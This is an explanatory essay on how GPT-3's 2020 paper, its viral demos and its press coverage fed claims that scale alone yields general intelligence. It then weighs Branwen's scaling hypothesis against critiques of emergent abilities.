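# The 2020 reception of GPT-3 as proof that scale yields general intelligence

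## What the GPT-3 paper tested and found

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The American company OpenAI presented it in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a neural network that are adjusted during training, which was ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every prediction. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that a model of this size could do many language tasks after a few examples in its input, with no further training. After outsiders gained access to GPT-3 that summer, some people went much further and claimed that making such models bigger would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason and learn across roughly the range of tasks humans can. The paper made a narrower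 case, based mostly on benchmark scores.

### Prediction, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average penalty is called the loss, and lower is better. People don't have to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token. To produce new text, the program picks a token according to the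 probabilities, adds it to the end of the input, and runs the model again.

Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it, which meant training it further, and changing its parameters, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper on GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, OpenAI described this combination as the basis of the best systems of the day, but doubted that people could keep producing datasets on the scale the method would need. Brown and colleagues raised two more objections in the GPT-3 paper. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn accidental patterns in it, so that its score overstates its ability. People also don't need thousands of examples to learn most language tasks; an instruction or a couple of demonstrations is often enough.

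GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had already attempted tasks without fine-tuning. Larger versions of GPT-2 did better than smaller ones, and *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) attributes OpenAI's decision to build a far bigger model to that trend. But GPT-2's results were still poor. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and trailed the best systems by more than 35 points on CoQA, a test of conversation about a passage.

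### The experiment

GPT-3's design is close to GPT-2's. Both are transformers, networks whose "attention" layers weigh the earlier tokens when predicting the next one. The only architectural difference Brown and colleagues reported is that some of GPT-3's layers attend only to a sparse, mostly local selection of those tokens. But GPT-3 was over 100 times larger, and its training data were larger and more varied. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

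Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 therefore mixes the effects of size and data. For a cleaner comparison, the team trained eight models of the new design, each on 300 billion tokens. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Strictly speaking, the name "GPT-3" refers only to the largest.

The researchers then tested all eight without changing their parameters. Everything specific to a task went into the prompt, the text that a model receives and continues. They used three settings:

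- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- **One-shot:** it contains one worked example, normally with an instruction.
- **Few-shot:** it contains as many worked examples as are useful and will fit, typically 10 to 100.

The model's context window, the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once, limited how many examples a few-shot prompt could hold. These examples were few relative to a fine-tuning dataset, and the model had already been pretrained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

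Addition shows the method at its simplest. The real few-shot test put 50 solved sums in the prompt. A version cut down to two would look like this:

| Line | Text in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124 | Worked example |
| 2 | Q: What is 17 plus 32? A: 49 | Worked example |
| 3 | Q: What is 98 plus 45? A: | Problem to solve |

The model receives all three lines as one string of text. It has no separate channel for instructions and no calculator. As in pretraining, it predicts what comes next, and after the last "A:" the most likely continuation should be "143". The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so they don't help with a new prompt that leaves them out.

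Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" for any adaptation that happens through the prompt alone, whether the model learns a new task or recognises one from its pretraining.

Many of the other tests did not require free-form answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers computed the probability the model assigned to each option and took the most probable one as its answer. They drew the worked examples at random from each benchmark's training set. Where they could, they tried several numbers of examples on a development set, then used the best number on the test set.

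### Results across the benchmarks

The scores ranged from the best on record to pure chance. This selection sets GPT-3's few-shot results beside the best earlier ones that Brown and colleagues could find, most of them from fine-tuned models:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
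| CoQA | Answer a series of questions about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Answer hard school science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Natural Questions | Answer detailed factual questions | 29.9 | 44.5 |

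*Scores are percentages of correct answers, except that CoQA and DROP use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and SuperGLUE averages several measures.*

TriviaQA was among GPT-3's strongest results. GPT-3 answered using only what was stored in its parameters, while the earlier system, which scored 68.0%, had been fine-tuned and could search an index of 21 million documents. Scores rose steadily with model size, from 7% for the smallest of the eight models. This is consistent with the idea that bigger models retain more facts, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning.

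SuperGLUE gives a fairer picture of GPT-3's performance. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, slightly above the 69.0 of BERT-Large, an older model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 needed strikingly little labelled data, but it was nearly 500 times the size of BERT-Large, which had some 355 million parameters. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0 with only 11 billion parameters.

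GPT-3's scores also varied widely across the tasks included in the average. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, it reached 92%. On WiC, which asks whether a word such as "outfitter" has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where chance is 50%. The team tried several phrasings of the WiC task, but none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 tended to be weak at tasks that involved comparing two pieces of text, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

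### Arithmetic and the jump between model sizes

Brown and colleagues devised arithmetic tests to see whether the model could do more than recall text. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 solved 100% of two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit additions, roughly 10% of five-digit additions, and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised these answers, the researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems and found 17. Many wrong answers also looked like slips in calculation, such as failing to carry a one, and Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was attempting the computation. Both findings are evidence against a simple lookup table. But accuracy fell steeply with each extra digit, which is evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the general procedure for addition, since a person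 or program that knows the procedure has no special trouble with four digits.

Smaller models were much worse at arithmetic. The 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 11.9% of two-digit additions and the 13-billion model 55.5%. On three-digit additions, the 13-billion model solved 8.4%, against about 80% for the full GPT-3. No other result in the paper made size look so powerful, and sudden gains of this kind later became central to the argument about scale. But the full GPT-3 had more than thirteen times as many parameters as the next largest model, while every other step in the series multiplied them by less than three. The results therefore can't show whether the ability appeared abruptly or rose gradually across that gap.

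### Could readers tell its articles from real ones?

In a separate test of fluency, the team took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had several models write an article of about 200 words for each. The prompt also included three earlier news articles to set the genre. For each model, around 80 people in the United States then read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged which were which.

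"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether people could tell news articles generated by GPT-3 models from articles written by humans. People were right 52% of the time with the 175-billion-parameter model, where guessing gives 50%. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 86% with a deliberately bad control model. A second experiment, with articles of about 500 words, again gave 52% for the largest model. No one picked out the best outputs.

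However, the readers could not look anything up, and they were judging style more than truth. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the model had no access to the facts behind a headline and that factual errors could reveal that an article was machine-written. They also wrote that GPT-3's longer passages sometimes repeated themselves, contradicted themselves or lost coherence. Such faults are harder to spot in a short news item.

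### One chart for 42 benchmarks

A chart near the front of the paper plots average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size, with a rising line for each of the three settings. The zero-shot line rises steadily, but the few-shot line rises faster, so the gap between them widens as the models grow. The researchers inferred from this that larger models make better use of examples in the prompt.

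The chart is reasonable evidence for that inference, which is about a trend, but it is a weak measure of general ability. It averages tests on which guessing earns half the marks with tests on which guessing earns almost nothing, and a model's average can rise while its WiC score stays at chance. Brown and colleagues cautioned that the aggregate should not be seen as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

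GPT-3 might also have seen some of the test questions during training. OpenAI had tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left part of it in, and training was too expensive to repeat. The team instead rescored each benchmark without the items that shared a run of words, usually 13 at most, with the training data. Most scores hardly changed. The paper marks two results with an asterisk. One is for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, where the score fell by three points. The other is for the Winograd pronoun test, where 132 of the 273 items appeared in the training data in a different format. The researchers dropped several other tests because the training data contained nearly all of them. The check is fairly reassuring, though the researchers conceded that the discarded items might have been harder than the rest, which would hide an effect of memorisation.

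### The limits that the researchers set out

GPT-3's few-shot performance was the paper's main finding, but Brown and colleagues did not know whether the examples in a prompt taught the model a new task or helped it identify one it had already learned in pretraining. They expected the answer to vary by task. Translation must come from pretraining, since nobody can learn French from a page of examples. Unscrambling words looked more like learning from the prompt. When asked to remove random punctuation inserted between a word's letters, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Such strings seldom occur in ordinary text, although the team could not confirm that the training data lacked them. When asked to restore words spelled backwards, a task no harder for a person, GPT-3 succeeded less than 1% of the time in every setting.

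Whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or recognized tasks it had already practised in training matters to claims about general intelligence. Learning unfamiliar tasks from a handful of examples is close to what people mean by the term. A system that instead draws on a vast range of practised tasks may be just as useful, but it will fail on tasks outside that range. The 2020 benchmarks could not settle which GPT-3 was doing, and later experiments on in-context learning investigated the question.

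The researchers wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add a different approach. They noted that pretraining treats every token as equally important, even filler, and that useful assistants may need to pursue goals as well as predict text. They also noted that a model trained only on text has no experience of the physical world; GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. As remedies, they suggested learning the training objective from human judgements, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding images.

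As the models grew, loss kept falling along nearly the curve predicted from earlier, smaller models, and most task scores improved. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" was cautiously optimistic about scale as a result, concluding that models of such a size might be "an important ingredient" in building general language systems that can adapt to new tasks.

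## How demos and press coverage made GPT-3 look generally intelligent

### From a quiet paper to a viral week

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, and it drew little attention. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and early believer in scaling, recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that it came out "to no fanfare and much scoffing". Critics thought it absurd to train such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote within days that the new model was "just a bigger GPT-2". The earliest headline collected in *GPT-3*, Dale's (2020) survey of the year's coverage, appeared on the technology site ZDNet on 1 June: GPT-3 "hints at the limits of language models for AI".

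On 11 June OpenAI announced an API, an interface that let other people's software send a prompt to the model on OpenAI's servers and get back a continuation. OpenAI (2020) called it "general-purpose" and invited users to try it on "virtually any English language task", but also cautioned that success "generally varies depending on how complex the task is". The wording is accurate, because "general-purpose" describes the interface, where a user can type any task into a text box, whether or not the model can do it. But readers could easily take the phrase to mean a general-purpose intelligence, especially since OpenAI also explained in the announcement that it wanted commercial products partly to fund its work on AGI.

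In June, only a few companies, such as Quizlet and Reddit, and a few researchers had access to GPT-3, while others joined a waiting list. OpenAI then sent out invitations over several weeks and let in a larger group around the week of 13 July, according to *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

GPT-3 went viral in the week of 13 July 2020. That Monday, the web developer Sharif Shameem posted a video of a tool that turned descriptions of web pages into code, and on 17 July he posted a working app made the same way. The same day, an investor reported that GPT-3 had continued one of his investment memos, including a section on risk. The designer Jordan Singer followed on 18 July with a plugin that seemed to design app screens. OpenAI had gained 16,000 Twitter followers since the GPT-3 paper appeared, and Business of Business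 (2020) reported that 5,000 of them had arrived in the previous five days.

### What GPT-3 did in the demos

Shameem's layout generator had a box for a description and a space where the result appeared. He typed requests such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", and in another demo he described the logo, search box and two light-grey buttons of Google's home page. The generator used a few-shot prompt with just two samples, according to Analytics Drift's *The Largest NLP Model Can Now Generate Code Automatically*. GPT-3 continued the text with JSX, a notation for page elements used with React, a popular library for building web interfaces. Shameem's app, which was ordinary software, then rendered the code.

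The demos applied the paper's method to code, and the results unsettled some good programmers. John Carmack, who pioneered 3D graphics in video games, wrote that the "almost accidental" discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code" gave him a slight shiver. MIT Technology Review quoted him in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, published on 20 July. But the pages in the videos were short and built from common parts, such as buttons and search boxes. Code for these is all over the web, so producing it correctly is weak evidence that GPT-3 could write a long or unusual program.

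The React app of 17 July was a harder test than a layout, which only has to look right, because an app also has to keep track of data and respond to clicks. GPT-3 wrote that logic from a description, and the React library and the browser ran it. Shameem announced that the app was "functioning" and that he was still in awe, but he did not say how many attempts had failed.

Some accounts were also unclear about what the developers had done. Business Insider reported that Shameem had trained GPT-3 on code from sites such as GitHub, and Singer wrote that he had "trained" it on a few examples, by which he meant that he had typed them into the prompt. A reader who took "trained" literally would have thought the system had permanently learned a new skill.

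Singer's demo is the easier one to take apart, because he explained it himself. His first post was titled, in effect, for maximum excitement: "This changes everything." He had built a plugin for Figma, a design program, "to design for you". In his newsletter, I build my ideas (2020), he set out the steps:

1. Singer wrote a prompt with two examples. Each paired a description of an app with the same content in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data.
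2. GPT-3 continued the pattern. It made up a new description, of a photo-sharing app much like Instagram, and wrote the matching JSON. One group, "navigation", held a camera icon, the title "Photos" and a message icon. Another, "photos", held a user icon, a photo, a heart and a chat bubble.
3. The plugin, which reused code from an earlier project, read the JSON and laid out a phone screen. Where the JSON called for a photo, the plugin fetched one from the image library Unsplash. It took the icons from a ready-made set called Feather.

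The JSON that Singer printed contains no positions, sizes or colours. Nearly everything that made the result look designed came from the plugin and from the people who had drawn the icons and taken the photographs. The printed JSON is missing a quotation mark, so a standard parser would reject it, although Singer may have dropped the mark when copying.

GPT-3's part of the work was still a real advance on Singer's earlier tool, which relied on a language service he had trained on a set of commands and drew one shape at a time. GPT-3 needed only two examples to handle a description with many parts. Later in the same Twitter thread, Singer, posting as jsngr (2020), wrote that more was happening in the plugin "than I'd like to admit", and he warned in the newsletter that not every example would work. Far more people probably saw the video than read either remark.

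### Why selected successes are weak evidence

Demos leave out the failures that a benchmark score would count, and in July 2020 GPT-3 still failed often. The data scientist Max Woolf used it to write joke tweets and estimated that 30–40% were usable, against 5–10% with GPT-2. Willison (2020) quoted the estimate on his blog on 18 July, together with Woolf's conclusion that this was a massive improvement but that a failure rate of 60–70% was "patently unsuitable for a production application". The estimate is one person's judgement of one kind of joke, not a measurement of GPT-3's ability, but it suggests how many failures a page of good examples can leave out.

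If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over ten tries, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of giving its user something to post, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance. One good tweet picked from ten tries therefore barely distinguishes the two models, even though one is three times as reliable as the other. Fiction seems to have needed similar sifting. Dale cites Branwen's estimate that finding one sample worth showing meant going through about 100 from GPT-2 and about five from GPT-3.

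One success is enough to prove that a model can produce a certain kind of output, and the demos covered a remarkable range. Dynamically Typed's list includes colour scales generated from emoji, film scripts rewritten as stories, plain English turned into legal prose, and a song called "Harry Potter" in the style of Taylor Swift. One model produced all of these without retraining between tasks, which is the best evidence of generality the demos offered. But people chose which tasks to post as well as which outputs. General intelligence is a claim about how well a system handles tasks that weren't picked because they suited it, and no number of selected successes can show that.

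The same caution applies to selected failures. The developer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 a series of questions, and Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) repeated two of its worst answers, that a pencil is heavier than a toaster and that there are "three bonks in a quoit". Those answers show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not how often it went wrong.

Restricted access added to the hype. In Page Street Labs' *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, the machine-learning researcher Delip Rao warned that the demo videos did not show the system's real speed and that their makers had cherry-picked the results to varying degrees. He advised viewers to treat the videos as an upper bound on what the technology could do. Most of the early ones he saw came from alumni of Y Combinator, a programme that funds start-ups, and he thought many people posted screenshots mainly to show that they had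 been given access. Rao considered this clever marketing but said he had no data on whether OpenAI had planned it. OpenAI said it limited access because of the risk of misuse, such as spam and harassment, which is a plausible reason.

Developers with something to demonstrate got access to GPT-3 before many researchers who wanted to test it. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, had to use it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. He had GPT-3 write a reply to a set of philosophers' essays about it, and the reply impressed people. He disclosed that he had replaced some of GPT-3's first attempts at a sentence with later ones within each reply, and had shared only the two most interesting replies. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* reported his remarks that a serious assessment would need the API, many trials per task and no cherry-picking, and that most researchers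 lacked access.

The best-known case of selection came later, when the Guardian ran an opinion piece on 8 September 2020 headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to Tobitt (2020), *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece*, Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, generated eight essays with GPT-3. Amana Fontanella-Khan, the paper's US opinion editor, then combined the parts she found "most thought-provoking" into one. The human-written prompt set the thesis, asking for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. It also supplied the lines in which the robot introduces itself, some of which The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) reproduced: "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence."

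The Guardian explained the method in a note under the article but had not published the eight originals by the time Dale wrote his survey. Fontanella-Khan defended the piece by saying that she edits human writers in the same way and that it was representative of GPT-3's best outputs. That is a fair account of opinion editing, but because an editor chose the order of the paragraphs, readers can't use the essay to judge the coherence of GPT-3's longer passages, one of the model's known weaknesses. Readers shared the article more than 46,000 times in its first three days.

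### What the press claimed

Very little of the professional coverage called GPT-3 generally intelligent, and most of the praise was for its fluency. Dale found that the technology press mixed admiration with warnings about limits, while mainstream headlines were more alarming, though usually the articles themselves were less so.

The MIT Technology Review article of 20 July is typical in separating the quality of GPT-3's text from the question of its intelligence. It called the text "shockingly good" but denied that the model was intelligent, attributing its versatility to "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". As evidence, it cited GPT-3's blunders and an impression that even the good passages read like cut-and-paste jobs. But it also conceded that exactly what went on inside the model wasn't clear, so its verdict on intelligence was more confident than the evidence allowed. Wired's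 headline on 22 July was more measured, saying that GPT-3 showed "how far the field has come" and also how far it had to go.

Farhad Manjoo's New York Times column of 29 July had the most alarming headline of the group, that machines were getting "terrifyingly good" at writing. The claim was still only about writing, and a machine can write well enough to pass for a person without being able to plan, check facts or learn an unfamiliar job. But most people have only met fluent prose from other people, so they reasonably take it as a sign of the abilities that usually come with it. The headline could leave a reader believing in a general intelligence that the column had not asserted.

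Enthusiasts and investors made claims about general intelligence more often than journalists, who reported them as other people's opinions. The Independent, quoted by Mind Matters (2020), reported on 20 July that some people had suggested GPT-3 was "showing self-awareness". On a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, posted on 29 July, a speaker said the excitement was about possible signs of "progress towards general artificial intelligence", just after remarking how surprising it was that a text model could do arithmetic. It was surprising, but the GPT-3 paper's own tests had shown that accuracy fell quickly as the problems got harder. Tech Brew had taken the opposite view on 20 July, writing that nobody could draw a straight line from GPT-3 to AGI, though the model could be both overhyped and "a step change".

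### Altman's tweet of 19 July

On 19 July, the day after Singer's thread, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He thanked people for their compliments and called the model impressive, but said it had "serious weaknesses" and sometimes made "very silly mistakes". He added that AI was going to change the world, that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse", and that there was still a lot to figure out.

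Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, criticized a tweet generator built on GPT-3 for producing harmfully biased sentences, and he suggested that OpenAI had released the API too soon. Altman replied that OpenAI shared the concern, and that this was a large part of why it had started with a beta and reviewed apps before they went live.

Many reports quoted only the opening of the tweet, or the opening and the weaknesses, which made it read as a plain denial. In the full tweet, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected only the idea that GPT-3, as it stood, deserved the July excitement. He did not mention AGI or say whether bigger models of the same kind would reach it. The introduction to *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection of essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, nevertheless lists him among those who thought claims that AGI was close were vastly overstated. That may well have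 been his opinion, but he didn't say so in the tweet. "Early glimpse" suggests that GPT-3 was the start of something much larger, and "a lot still to figure out" could refer to new ideas or mainly to engineering, so both sides of the later argument about scale could quote him.

### Chalmers and the "mindless path"

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, made the most careful statement of the larger claim in that same collection, published on the philosophy site Daily Nous on 30 July. He wrote that GPT-3 "is showing hints of general intelligence" and that it suggested "a potential mindless path" to AGI. MIT Technology Review had used "mindless" to dismiss the model, but Chalmers used it to describe the training, which only analyses the statistics of language. He argued that a system needs some of the capacities that make up general intelligence to predict language really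 well, so this training may produce them without anyone designing them in.

Part of his evidence was what the demos had made famous, such as writing programs from informal instructions. He also mentioned chess and Go, which GPT-3 played "not especially well". Better evidence came from Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who was looking for GPT-3's limits and had no product to launch. She had spent years building Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *iijjkk* change to? Mitchell tried such puzzles on GPT-3, which gave reasonable answers, including *iijjll*, without being trained to solve them. It did worse than Copycat, but Copycat could do nothing else.

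Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI, was more guarded in her own essay, writing that GPT-3 was "not some kind of human-level AI" and was far from human performance on most tasks. Unlike most of the July posts, her essay identified which examples she had cherry-picked and which were the first output. In one of the first outputs, GPT-3 correctly continued a pattern in "Roish", a language Askell had made up. Roish was almost certainly not in its training data, but many similar patterns were, and she had begun to doubt that anyone could easily separate generalising to a new task from recombining old ones.

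Chalmers also hedged, saying human-level AGI was "probably decades away." He expected language models to have limits in principle, for instance in perception and action, though he thought other mechanisms might make up for them. His case did not depend on GPT-3 already being intelligent. "The point is not so much GPT-3 but where it is going," he wrote. He expected further progress because GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 almost entirely by being a larger model of the same kind, trained on more text.

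## The argument that scale alone produces general intelligence

Chalmers expected further progress because GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 mainly by being larger. Gwern Branwen made the fullest argument that larger models would keep improving until they reached general intelligence. He made it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote in the months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. He has since revised the essay, so the date of each passage matters.

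### Four steps from prediction to intelligence

Branwen's 2020 argument comes down to four steps:

1. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation.
2. Once a model has learned the easy patterns in text, it can reduce its loss further only by reasoning and by knowing about the world.
3. Training therefore produces these abilities without anyone programming them.
4. So developers need no fundamentally new idea to reach general intelligence, only far larger training runs.

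Good evidence supported the first step. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law of model size, data and computation. Under a power law, each tenfold increase shrinks the loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the depth and width of the network hardly mattered. Branwen had nevertheless expected the curve to flatten by about 100 billion parameters. He changed his mind when GPT-3 passed that size with no clear sign of flattening.

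He explained the second step with rough figures for a model's loss per character during training. He measured loss in bits, where one bit is the loss from guessing between two equally likely options.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and how to punctuate |
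| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

The later gains are tiny. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that knows nothing about gender and guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit over the 73-character sentence, or less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Remembering whether a character is dead improves prediction by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen concluded that the last reductions in loss require the most intelligence, and that a model able to predict text as well as a person would have to understand what a person understands.

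The argument is hard to fault for a model that already predicts text as well as people do. But if understanding lowers the loss so little, a model might keep lowering its average loss for a very long time by learning more names, dates and stock phrases.

Branwen's answer, and the third step of his argument, was that memorising eventually stops working. A network can memorise thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add, but it can't memorise every sum on the internet. With enough data, the simplest model that predicts the sums is one that does arithmetic. (His passage on this cites a 2021 paper, so the current version dates from 2021 or later.) GPT-3's arithmetic got much worse with each extra digit, which suggests that it had at best partly learned the rules. Branwen blamed some of the errors on the way the model splits numbers into tokens, and noted that writing the numbers with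 commas markedly improved its five-digit sums.

### The strong and weak versions

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, "we can simply train ever larger" networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will follow. The weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, is that researchers must still find the right algorithms for each part of a mind, such as memory or planning, before scaling it up. Both versions require enormous amounts of computation.

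Even in the strong version of the argument, a bigger GPT-3 would be only part of an AGI. Branwen called GPT-3 "not the whole picture, but a big part". In 2020 he imagined a future system that would also learn from video and other data, and would use its language model as the core of an agent that planned and learned by reinforcement.

He also gave reasons for doubt, in a passage that nostalgebraist quoted in July 2021. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because many methods achieve intelligence in theory but need an impossibly large computer in practice. He thought the necessary text might not exist, and that models might have to be unimaginably larger or might need a different architecture for abstract thought. They might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind, so his case depends on how much more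 intelligent it was than GPT-2.

### Working the formula

For the relation between loss and computation, Branwen took a formula from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second, kept up for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them:

- **GPT-3:** 2.57 × 3,640^(−0.048) ≈ 1.73
- **1,000 times more computation:** 2.57 × 3,640,000^(−0.048) ≈ 1.24

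Each tenfold increase takes about 10% off the loss, and halving it takes nearly two million times as much computation.

Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had "halved" GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but he compared figures in different units. He got the first figure from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, and the loss is its logarithm. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, which gives the loss in bits. The formula behind the 1.73 figure uses nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis of the GPT-3 paper's results, puts a model of about GPT-2's size at a loss of 2.2, which supports this reading. The loss therefore fell from about 2.30 to 1.73, or 25%. This is still a rough figure, because OpenAI measured the two models on different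 text.

The correction helps Branwen's argument in one way. He asked what a further drop in loss of about 30% might bring, if halving the loss had already brought so much. If the loss fell only 25% from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the next thousandfold increase in computation would reduce it by a slightly larger percentage than that.

His formula also sets no minimum loss, so it implies that enough computation would reduce the loss to zero. No model can do that, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form as L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets. The book treats such laws as local fits to data that may not hold elsewhere. Researchers also don't agree on why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

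### From lower loss to new abilities

The formula predicts loss, and nobody had a comparable formula for abilities. Branwen acknowledged that he knew of no one who had made a numerical prediction of where GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do. In a note dated December 2020, he wrote that almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly what larger models would be able to do.

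*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plotted the eight models' few-shot scores against their loss and showed that most kinds of task improved at similar, fairly steady rates. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words, however, stayed flat through the smaller models and then rose sharply. Loss was therefore a fair guide to a model's average score but a poor one to when it would acquire a particular skill.

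The blogger nostalgebraist centred his objection on this gap. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), he accepted that loss would keep falling and might even reach its minimum, and that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. But he denied that models would get smarter quickly enough for this to matter, because most of what people mean by intelligence might depend on the last small reduction in loss, which would take more computing power than anyone could afford.

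He thought GPT-3 was mostly more reliable at things GPT-2 could already do occasionally. Few-shot scores could hide this because they combine two skills, identifying the task from the prompt and performing it. In a translation test, for example, if the model already knows French, the examples mainly show it that the user wants a translation. A larger model may score higher only because it is better at identifying the task.

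This is a strong objection to treating the 2020 scores as proof of growing intelligence, but it did badly as a forecast. nostalgebraist expected future models to be useful but "banal", and to remain weak at abstract reasoning. By December 2026 models had made large advances in reasoning and mathematics, though with training methods that GPT-3 lacked. When he posted the draft in November 2021, he said he no longer endorsed all of it, and added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

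### How "few-shot" became "emergent"

Discussion of GPT-3 was shifting from how a model used its examples to what size alone could produce. Brown and colleagues had used neutral terms that left open whether a model learned from its prompt or recognised a familiar task. Branwen was soon asking what was "left to emerge" as loss fell further. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised an October 2020 workshop at which researchers discussed how much GPT-3 had gained from scale.

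In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They added that such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models, and they included GPT-3's arithmetic among their examples. The definition describes a difference between smaller and larger models, but it doesn't explain the difference or imply that the larger models have acquired a new kind of reasoning.

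Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the pattern. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. Its chance of a fully correct answer is then the per-digit accuracy raised to the fifth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all five are right |
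|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 65% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The left column rises in equal steps, but the right column starts near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement with model size looked much smoother.

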